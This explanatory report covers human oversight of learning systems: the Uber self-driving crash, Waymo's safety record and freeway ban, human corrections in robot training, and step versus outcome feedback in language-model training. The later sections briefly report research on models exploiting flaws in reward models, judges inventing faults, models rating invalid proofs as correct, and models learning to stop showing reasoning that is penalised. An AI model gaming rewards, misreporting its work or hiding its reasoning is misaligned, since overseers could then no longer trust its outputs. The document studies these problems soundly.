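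| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, but not one that would enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around her |
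| 1.2 | It predicted a collision and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking |
| About 1 | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the software sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turned the wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers routinely encountered them.

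Uber had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous. During that second, the software would check the hazard again or the safety driver would take over, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. In Tempe, by the time the delay started, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision.

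In that situation, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation (not the NTSB's), braking at the software's normal maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have slowed the car to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached full strength at once. At that speed, Herzberg would have had a much better chance of surviving.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in self-driving mode. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Assuming perfect sensors, its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's own simulation, its software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the original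 impact. This is weaker evidence because Uber had changed the software after the crash. Waymo avoided testing newer software on old take-overs for much the same reason.

Uber therefore relied on a person to make the last correction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive safety driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But Uber's safety drivers were supposed to take over from the software only if a collision was truly imminent, while the software was designed to rely on them to step in, and neither acted in time.

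### Overseers who rarely need to act

The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

This seems to go beyond one person's misconduct. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award a few months earlier. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Research in several industries has found that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

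Waymo's figures suggest that safety drivers rarely need to prevent a collision. Its simulations predicted that 29 take-overs in 6.1 million miles, or about one every 210,000 miles, would have ended in a contact if the driver hadn't intervened. At that rate, a safety driver who covers 100 miles per shift and works 220 shifts a year would prevent a collision about once in ten years, and could be inattentive on almost any day without consequences. Staying attentive gets harder as the software improves, because the driver has less to do but still has only a second or two to act when something goes wrong.

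Test drivers need help to stay attentive, and Uber had removed some of that help. Until about five months before the crash, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to take notes. Uber then simplified the note-taking and gave it to the driver, which let the company run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second employee could also spot hazards and remind the driver to watch the road.

Uber had a camera pointed at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager but lacked experience in safety management. The NTSB listed poor supervision and inadequate risk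 assessment among the contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which she may have made because drugs had impaired her judgement.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also made the car less dependent on the driver by leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, removing the one-second delay and limiting its test cars to 25 mph.

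### Why counting take-overs misleads

California has required companies that test self-driving cars there to report "disengagements", the industry's term for switching out of self-driving mode. The number of disengagements per mile depends on both the quality of the software and how cautious the safety drivers are, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean better software.

Two hypothetical companies each test the same software for 10,000 miles, and each meets five situations in which the software would crash the car. The first company's cautious drivers take control 50 times and prevent all five crashes. The second company's more relaxed drivers take control ten times and prevent four. The first company reports a disengagement every 200 miles and the second every 1,000, so the second looks five times better by that measure even though its car crashed.

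A test car can record few disengagements because its safety driver isn't watching the road. On the trip in Tempe, the software handed back control once, 19 minutes before the crash, and the only other disengagement came 0.02 seconds before impact.

Publishing the count can also affect when safety drivers act. A company that wants a good figure has a reason to encourage them to wait, which leaves them less time to prevent a crash. It could also improve the figure by testing on easier roads.

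Schwall and colleagues note that California's definition covers only certain safety-related disengagements, whereas they count all of them. The narrower definition leaves out many irrelevant take-overs, but it still doesn't distinguish necessary take-overs from cautious ones. Simulated collisions per mile would be a better measure, because an early take-over that prevented nothing would not count against the software, but regulators would then have to trust or inspect each company's model of how other people react.

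### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026. The company still puts trained people behind the wheel at earlier stages. In July, it announced that it had begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist present.

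Without a safety driver, the software's mistakes play out on the road, and the company no longer has to simulate the result. Waymo publishes crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death (about three instead of 58). They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and the same reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

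These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on some adjustments. For example, Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers in only one of the four cities studied, Austin.

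The newer figures also help show how much safer the safety drivers made the software look in 2019. The 2020 paper lists three actual crashes that set off an airbag, or about 0.5 per million miles. Adding the five simulated ones raises the rate to 1.3, almost the same as the human rate of 1.32 that Waymo now uses for Phoenix. The actual crashes alone would have made the software look much safer than a human driver, when it may only have been about as safe. By June 2026, Waymo's rate in Phoenix was 0.30. Eight crashes are too few for a precise estimate, and the roads and years differ, but the comparison suggests the software improved a great deal after 2019.

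With nobody in the car to take over, most corrections come after the mistake and apply to the whole fleet. The company can pause part of the service or recall its software to fix a defect, and a regulator can restrict where the cars drive. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic.

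Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five of the operating areas that had them, out of 13 in total, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It was the second time that year that safety problems had stopped its freeway rides in California.

The restriction doesn't contradict Waymo's safety record, because the human crash rates in its comparison exclude freeways. The 2020 method of counting contacts might not have revealed this problem, because a car that drives into a closed work zone without touching anything adds nothing to the count, although it could have killed a road worker.

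Like an instructor, a regulator has to decide how long to let mistakes continue, but a self-driving car's mistake can recur in every car that runs the same software. One incident may be enough for engineers to find the fault, so further incidents add risk and teach them little. Restricting only freeway driving stopped the known danger while letting the cars keep driving and learning on city streets.

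The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Meanwhile, Waymo says it will continue testing with trained specialists in the car (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

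## Robots trained on rescued and failed attempts

Developers of self-driving cars simulate collisions because real ones could kill someone. Engineers can let a real robot arm fail many times a day as it learns to plug in a memory card or fold a shirt, so they can train it both on attempts that a person rescued and on attempts that it completed or failed alone.

### Correcting a robot arm less and less

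Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system called HIL-SERL. It trains a robot arm as follows:

1. A person steers the arm through the task about ten times, and engineers use the camera images to train a program that recognises when the task is complete.
2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The arm practises by reinforcement learning. It earns a reward for completing the task and nothing otherwise. The person watches and can take over at any moment.
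4. The software learns equally from two stores of data. One holds the demonstrations and the person's corrections, and the other holds everything that happened during practice, including the robot's failures.

HG-DAgger, the method in which a driving program copies a human's take-overs, learns only from what the human did. The researchers compared the two methods using the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of interventions. These are some of the results, each from 100 tests without human help:

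| Task | Training time for HIL-SERL | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL succeeded every time on all 12 tasks, while imitation succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. Imitation also limits a robot to the speed of the people it copies, and it took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

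A perfect score in 100 tests is less conclusive than it looks, because a robot that fails 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting one. The objects started within a few centimetres of their usual positions, and the researchers did not test the robots in messier surroundings.

The researchers also tested whether the corrections were necessary. A robot given 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so, but no corrections, inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of tests and never fitted the dashboard panel. Without demonstrations or corrections, it learned neither task. But a robot learned to flip an object in a pan with 100 per cent success from demonstrations and its own practice, without corrections. Corrections seem to matter most when a robot practising alone is unlikely to succeed by chance.

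### When to step in, and for how long

Luo and colleagues advise a person overseeing a robot to step in when it is heading for a position it can't recover from, or when it is stuck in a habit that would take a long time to unlearn. They recommend intervening often at first, to show the robot how to succeed from many different positions, and less often as it improves. They found that robots learned faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let them explore. By the end of training, the robots needed no interventions.

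The researchers also warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. Suppose a person always takes over when the memory card is halfway to its slot and pushes it in. The training data then contain many successes that started from the halfway position, so the program may rate that position highly even though the robot can't finish from there. The researchers found that such overestimates can make training unstable, especially early on. If the person only straightens the card and lets go, the robot has to attempt the rest, and the data record whether it succeeds.

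This advice is hard to follow with a beginner. The researchers say their early interventions were long, because the robot could do so little, and became shorter as it improved.

### Learning to make espresso

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to tasks that take minutes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a large model that controls two robot arms using camera images and a written instruction. The company had already trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and it then used a new method, RECAP, to improve the model at particular tasks, such as making a double espresso.

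The robot has 200 seconds to grind the beans, press down the grounds, lock their holder into the machine, place a cup, make the coffee and serve it. Dropping the holder or spilling the coffee counts as a failure.

Training starts with people demonstrating the task by remote control, and then the robot tries it. For the espresso task, the company collected 414 attempts that the robot made alone and 429 in which an expert made corrections. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

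From these results, a second program learns to estimate how much longer the robot will need from any given moment, with failure counting as a very long time. Suppose it estimates 90 seconds to go. One second later, the estimate should be 89. If the robot has picked up the holder cleanly and the estimate is 85, its actions were four seconds better than expected. If it has fumbled and the estimate is 110, they were 21 seconds worse. This difference, called the "advantage" of the actions, lets the program find mistakes in a successful attempt and good moves in a failed one, although people judged only the final result.

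The engineers label roughly the best 40 per cent of the robot's actions "positive" and the rest "negative", with every human correction labelled "positive". The model trains on all the actions and their labels, so it can learn from the bad ones too. When it makes coffee afterwards, the engineers set the label to "positive" so that it produces the kind of action that was better than expected instead of copying the bad ones.

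One round of this more than doubled the number of successful espressos per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The robot succeeded in at least 90 per cent of attempts and once made espresso for 13 hours straight. RECAP brought similar gains in folding many kinds of laundry. The robot's output of assembled cardboard boxes fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

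### What the corrections contributed

The company did not compare robots trained with and without corrections on the same task, so it is unclear how much each kind of attempt contributed to the improvement. The best evidence comes from folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot learned only from attempts it made alone. After two rounds of 300 attempts, its output had risen by about 50 per cent. By then it was nearly as fast as the expert, who found the robot hard to correct.

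This fits the company's view of corrections. Amin and colleagues say corrections help with large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They are less useful for details such as speed, partly because taking over disrupts the task and even experts correct inconsistently.

It is unclear whether another test shows how much a robot can learn without corrections, because the paper gives conflicting accounts of the training data. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of training, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text says the robot learned this without any intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections.

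*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* by Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) gives a clearer comparison, using a simulated car on a busy motorway. When the program learned only from supervised drives, half of its test drives ended in a crash or off the road. When it also learned from unsupervised drives, this fell to 34 per cent. The program could learn from failures in the unsupervised drives because the researchers labelled each one as a case in which help would have come too late.

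### Who gets the credit for a rescue

A rescued attempt can look like the robot's own success. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, completes 60 alone, and succeeds with help in 38 of the other 40. If the records show only the results, the robot appears to succeed 98 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues point out that this affected their own graphs of HG-DAgger, whose real success rate was probably lower than the rate recorded during training.

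Each record should therefore show who was in control at every step. In this example, engineers would then know that the robot had completed 60 attempts alone. Its true success rate could still be anywhere from 60 to 100 per cent, because it might have recovered in some or all of the other 40 attempts if the person had waited. Waymo uses simulation to narrow this kind of gap, but a robot arm can repeat the task without help. HIL-SERL and a newer system, *ReF-HIL* (2026), both tested their finished robots this way.

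The same mistake can distort what the robot learns. RECAP trains its estimate of the time remaining on how each attempt ended. If the robot lets the coffee holder slip and the expert saves it, the estimate may treat the slip as a minor delay. Attempts without help should counteract this, because in some of them the holder falls. That is one reason to collect both kinds, although the company did not test this effect separately.

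The problem gets worse if engineers reward the robot for actions taken during a rescue. Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted to do this in *Q-OIL* so that the robot would explore the kinds of actions people had shown it. Suppose each rescue step earns a bonus of 0.5 and each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the mistake just before the rescue 0.45 of credit, and the action before that about 0.41. The robot would learn to get into trouble, like the simulated car that drove towards the edge of the road because a human had always saved it there.

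To prevent this, they keep two estimates of how good each action is. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other counts only the task's real reward, and the software uses it to work out what an action will lead to. The rescue keeps its bonus of 0.5, but the mistake before it gets none. Safe Sarsa similarly prevents an interruption from changing the value of earlier actions. In simulation and on real robots, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing methods.

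A person who takes control of a robot may still act badly. RECAP treats every correction as good, but Teegavarapu and colleagues analysed about 40,000 steps of human correction and found that the actions were worse than those in demonstrations. The trained robots often preferred a different solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, assumes that corrections vary in quality because humanoids are hard to control remotely. Recording who was in control lets engineers choose how much to trust the human's steps, and change that choice later.

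### Experiments that varied the timing

Two experiments from 2026 varied how early an expert took over while keeping the amount of expert data the same. At first sight, one supports waiting and the other acting early.

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that had to open a drawer, pick up an object lying at an unfamiliar angle and put it in place. The robot could already open the drawer but had trouble with the grasp. An expert program took over at one of six fixed points and finished the task, and the robot then trained on what the expert had done. The robot later succeeded 42 per cent of the time when the expert had taken over immediately, and 78 per cent when the expert had waited until step 80. With an immediate take-over, much of the expert's data showed how to open the drawer, which the robot did not need to learn.

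Waiting for the robot to fail did not work well either. In a wider comparison, the researchers called in the expert only after a failure. In 12 of 15 settings, robots trained this way did worse than robots trained on the same number of expert actions from complete demonstrations. The late rescues started from positions the robot should never have reached, and left out part of what it needed to learn.

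Zhu and colleagues studied how the delay between a robot's error and the expert's takeover affects what the robot learns. They point out that if the expert takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on its path. In their experiment, a simulated humanoid learned from the same amount of expert data for each length of delay. Its average score was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

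These results are compatible because the two experiments measured time from different starting points. In the drawer task, it was better for the expert to wait while the robot was doing something it had already mastered. With the humanoid, it was better to take over promptly once the robot had gone wrong. Together, the results suggest that the best time to take over is about when the robot reaches the part it can't do. But both experiments used simulated robots and experts, and the researchers measured only what the learner gained, not the harm that a late takeover might cause.

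An overseer can't always identify that moment, so Zhao and colleagues adjust the timing after each takeover. Their robot asks for help when its internal processing looks unfamiliar. If the expert's first move undoes what the robot was doing, the request came too late, and the robot asks sooner next time. If the robot would have made the same moves as the expert, the request came too early. The same checks could help human instructors tell whether they usually step in too soon.

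Supervisors of Zhu and colleagues' simulated cars sometimes reacted late, and sometimes waited on purpose to see whether the car would recover. Expert Intervention Learning treats a lack of intervention as approval, so when a supervisor waits deliberately, it wrongly labels the car's mistakes as acceptable. On the motorway, every test drive by a program trained this way ended in a crash or off the road. To let supervisors report such delays to the program afterwards, the researchers asked them to rate how late each take-over had been, on a four-point scale from a minor slip to a crash they could no longer prevent.

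Experienced overseers may need this most, since those in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues were slower to step in. Waiting longer avoids needless take-overs, but when the robot does not recover, the correction comes later and may teach it less.

### Why a robot arm can afford to fail

A failed attempt at inserting a memory card lasts at most ten seconds. The robot's 90 minutes of training included about 53 minutes of movement, enough for at least 320 attempts. In several of the HIL-SERL tasks, the arm returned to its starting position automatically, while in others a person had to put the objects back. A student pilot couldn't make 320 landings in 90 minutes, and a script can't put the aircraft back on the approach after a bad landing.

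The engineers also limited how hard the arm could push. Its controller works like a spring that pulls the arm towards a target position, so the force grows with the distance to the target. For example, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a target ten centimetres inside the motherboard, the arm would press with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. If the software keeps the target within one centimetre of the arm, the force is at most about 10 newtons. A wrong move then usually ends with the card resting against the slot, so the overseer can take several seconds to decide what to do.

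These measures reduce *H*, the harm, in the rule for when to wait. Suppose a badly folded shirt costs a minute of a technician's time, or about 50p. Even if waiting makes the failure certain, it is worthwhile if the lesson is expected to be worth more than 50p. For the student pilot flying too slowly near the ground, the expected cost of waiting was £500, so the lesson would have had to be worth more than that.

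When failures are easy to put right, robots can also learn skills in which nobody could rescue a failing attempt. In one HIL-SERL task, the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. The movement is too fast for a person to correct, so the researchers let every attempt run and rebuilt the tower when necessary. The robot learned the task in an hour and a quarter.

Practice also has some drawbacks. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo and colleagues point out that robots' grippers wear and their calibration drifts, so practice gradually changes the conditions the robot is learning about. They also cite research in which extra data from robots working alone often brought modest gains that levelled off, and sometimes made performance worse.

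They also warn about failures that nobody notices. A program that checks whether a robot has grasped an object can miss whatever its sensors do not measure. If it marks a bad grasp as a success, the robot learns to repeat it, so letting a robot fail does little harm only if the failure is labelled correctly. The program that judged the memory-card task was 97 per cent accurate on test images, and the engineers collected extra examples to correct some of its mistakes.

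## Marking each step or only the final answer in language-model training

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work through a maths problem in writing before they answer. Engineers can let a model fail thousands of times without breaking anything, but they still have to choose when to judge its work. A supervisor (a person or another program) can give step feedback, marking each step and flagging the first wrong one, or outcome feedback, letting the model finish and marking only the answer.

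Suppose a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 30. A model working out how many are left makes a mistake in its second step and later corrects it:

| Step | What the model writes | Step feedback, stopping at the first mistake | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 7 × 12 pens | Right | Rewarded |
| 2 | 7 × 12 = 74 | Wrong | Rewarded |
| 3 | 74 − 30 = 44 | Not marked | Rewarded |
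| 4 | Check: 70 + 14 = 84, so 74 was wrong | Not marked | Rewarded |
| 5 | 84 − 30 = 54 | Not marked | Rewarded |

Step feedback shows the model which step was wrong but gives it no credit for checking its work. Outcome feedback rewards the check, but it rewards the mistake "7 × 12 = 74" just as much. If the model had stopped at 44, outcome feedback would have penalised all three steps, even the correct first one.

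### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two approaches on primary-school word problems. They trained one version of their model to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. Another version attempted each problem many times and trained on the attempts that reached the right number, whatever the reasoning. Each version then made 96 attempts at every test problem and gave its most common answer. People checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each.

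| What the model learned from | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |

The two versions got about the same number of answers right, and final answers take far less work to supply than full solutions. But the version trained on answers alone reached more of its correct answers through bad reasoning. In one problem, about how many face masks a man uses every two days, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right total. Outcome feedback rewards that solution as much as a sound one.

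The size of the gap is uncertain because the checkers often disagreed. The rates of faulty reasoning were 4.8 and 7.9 per cent if both checkers had to find an error, and 18.0 and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a program that scores solutions, to predict whether an attempt would end in the right answer. Its scores for individual steps agreed with people's marks 85 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time with the outcomes it was trained to predict. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used the model instead of the answer key to choose which attempts to train on, faulty reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. Outcome feedback can therefore produce a reward model that judges steps fairly well, though this may be specific to maths, where bad steps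 seldom lead to right answers.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. People working for OpenAI marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model on these marks and another on final answers. For each test problem, a solver based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions and each reward model picked one. The model trained on steps picked a right answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, its picks were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

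The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, training both kinds of model on the same solutions and using their large reward model in place of human markers. Step feedback did better again, however much data they used. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in final answers because that earlier study had far fewer step marks.

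But Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver on this feedback. They showed that step marks produce a model that is better at judging finished solutions, but not whether training a model on those marks makes it better at solving problems.

### What stopping at the first mistake leaves out

For most of that study, people stopped marking a solution at its first wrong step. This took much less effort than an early phase in which they rated several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions in that phase turned into long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. Stopping at the first mistake also made the comparison with outcome feedback fairer, because without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is right takes about as much work as finding its first mistake.

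Nobody marked the steps that came next, however, so the data don't record whether the solver noticed its mistake or recovered from it. The reward model scores a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is right, so a mistake keeps the score low even if the solver recovers. If it gave the five steps about the pens 0.98, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.98, the solution would score about 0.04, whereas five clean steps at 0.95 each would score 0.77. This scoring is reasonable for picking among finished solutions, since the clean one is the safer choice. But if it were used as a reward for training, the solver would have little reason to check its work after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues marked even more harshly, counting every step after the first major mistake as wrong, including any correction.

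### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known case for outcome feedback, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a model called R1-Zero, which earned rewards for right answers, code that passed its tests and responses in the required format, but nobody marked its reasoning. The researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what a model could discover by itself.

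R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and the software compared each attempt with the others:

*advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group*

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes everything in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. A model that sometimes rechecks a calculation like 7 × 12 is right more often when it does, so checking becomes more common although nobody asked for it.

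R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about step 8,000 of 10,400.

These counts are a rough measure of checking, because the model's responses also grew much longer, which left room for more such words. The researchers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200. But the scores rose too, so at least some of the checking was probably useful.

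Guo and colleagues had also tried step rewards, and reported three difficulties:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is right. Programs may do this badly, and people cannot mark enough steps.
- The model learns to exploit flaws in the program that scores the steps, and retraining that program takes more computing.

The researchers documented such exploitation with a different reward model, which scored the helpfulness of finished answers. The scores it gave kept rising while the main model got worse at programming. The problem came from relying on a learned judge, which either kind of feedback can use. They also say their failures do not prove that step rewards can't work.

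Outcome feedback had drawbacks for DeepSeek as well. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, since its rewards did not depend on clarity. The company added worked examples and other rewards when it trained the final R1 model. DeepSeek had first tried two much smaller models, which showed no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their responses grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not reason more accurately.

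### How little a long failure teaches

If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *InT* that more than 80 per cent of groups of attempts contained no right answer at the start of training on a set of olympiad-level questions. In more than 60 per cent of failed attempts, the first error came after the 50th step. When a group does contain a success, outcome feedback penalises the good steps before the error in each failed attempt as well as the error itself.

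Marking each step can provide much more information than marking only the final answer. A yes-or-no answer provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, learning whether an attempt succeeded provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no. If a failed attempt has 100 steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its position provides another 6.6 bits. Step feedback would then carry roughly 80 times as much information per attempt, provided that whoever marks the steps is always right.

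In theory, more attempts can make up for this. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the length of an attempt. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from weaknesses in the training methods. But if the polynomial factor were the square of the length, a model making 100-step attempts could need 10,000 times as much data.

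### Correcting one step and letting the model continue

The most persuasive recent result in favour of step feedback comes from Yang and colleagues, who had a small model correct itself. When the model failed a problem, they gave it a reference solution and asked it to find its first wrong step and write a replacement. This works because comparing an attempt with a known solution is much easier than solving the problem.

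The first test of the corrections used 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. When the model continued from its original mistake, 0.07 per cent of its attempts succeeded, compared with 1.56 per cent when it continued from the replacement step. It solved 80 of the problems at least once from the replacement step and 29 from the original mistake. When it wrote the corrections without the reference solution, only 0.17 per cent of attempts succeeded.

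The researchers then trained the model to copy its own work up to the mistake, followed by the replacement step. On a set of 235 problems, the model solved 202 after this training, but only 111 when the training also included the rest of the corrected attempt. The researchers think that copying a whole solution makes the model less likely to explore other approaches later. People correcting robot arms similarly got better results by fixing a specific fault and handing back control than by finishing the task themselves.

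After this training and a further round with outcome rewards, the model's score on a test of olympiad problems rose by nearly 14 percentage points. The test had only 40 problems, hand-picked by the researchers, so the gain amounts to five or six problems. Part of the gain came from the outcome rewards, but the combination did better than outcome rewards alone. The result supports using step feedback to get a model started on problems it can't yet solve, then outcome feedback.

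### Judging steps automatically

DeepSeek's second difficulty, judging whether a step is right, has become easier in mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and marks the step wrong if the check fails. The system needs no human markers, but it can reject sound mathematics. In one example, a step used a true fact about divisibility, and the check failed only because the translation wrote the fact's name in a form that Lean's library did not accept.

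Even with an automatic checker, people have to decide what counts as a mistake. The system flags the first step that lacks a justification, while a standard test counts a missing justification only if it affects whether the solution is valid. During training, the number of flags earlier than the test's reference answer rose from 158 to 379. The researchers attribute most of this increase to the different definitions but have not tested that explanation. The system may also have begun to flag steps too readily.

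The way engineers combine the marks can also affect how long a model's solutions are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that adds up the rewards for each step. Under such a formula, a model can earn more by padding its solution with easy, correct steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can produce overlong reasoning unless something else restrains it. Multiplying the steps' probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did, favours shorter solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each score 0.60 and five score 0.77.

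For reasons like these, *VeriGate* (2026) combines step scores with a final-answer check, which is harder to exploit. Engineers also have to be careful about penalising reasoning that looks bad, because Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that this can teach a model to stop showing it.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute by looking at what the leading companies do. Many people believe that OpenAI used step rewards to train its o1 and o3 reasoning models, but OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the belief is an inference from the company's published research.

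### Learning to correct a complete attempt

Models can also learn from finding mistakes in finished work. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a model that answered each problem twice and learned to improve on its first answer. On the problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, its second answers were right 4.4 percentage points more often than its first. After training, the model fixed 14.5 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 9.5 per cent, and the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent.

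The researchers compared this with training on a fixed collection of wrong answers paired with right ones. In programming, the model trained that way was nearly as good at repairing faulty code it was given, but the training made it worse at correcting itself. Driving programs that only copied an expert had a similar weakness, because their training had not included recovering from their own mistakes.

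The most impressive result from judging complete attempts comes from another DeepSeek model, Shao, Luo and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They point out that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then rate them as correct, so they trained a judge model to read each finished proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1.

Like a student who reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, the judge could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing its faults. The researchers added a second judge to check whether the faults were real, and the average quality score of the first judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

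The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

*0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)*

If a model writes a worthless proof and claims it is perfect, it receives no reward. If it admits the failure and identifies the real faults, it receives 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives the full reward of 1. The model therefore does better by admitting a mistake than by hiding it, and better still by fixing it before finishing.

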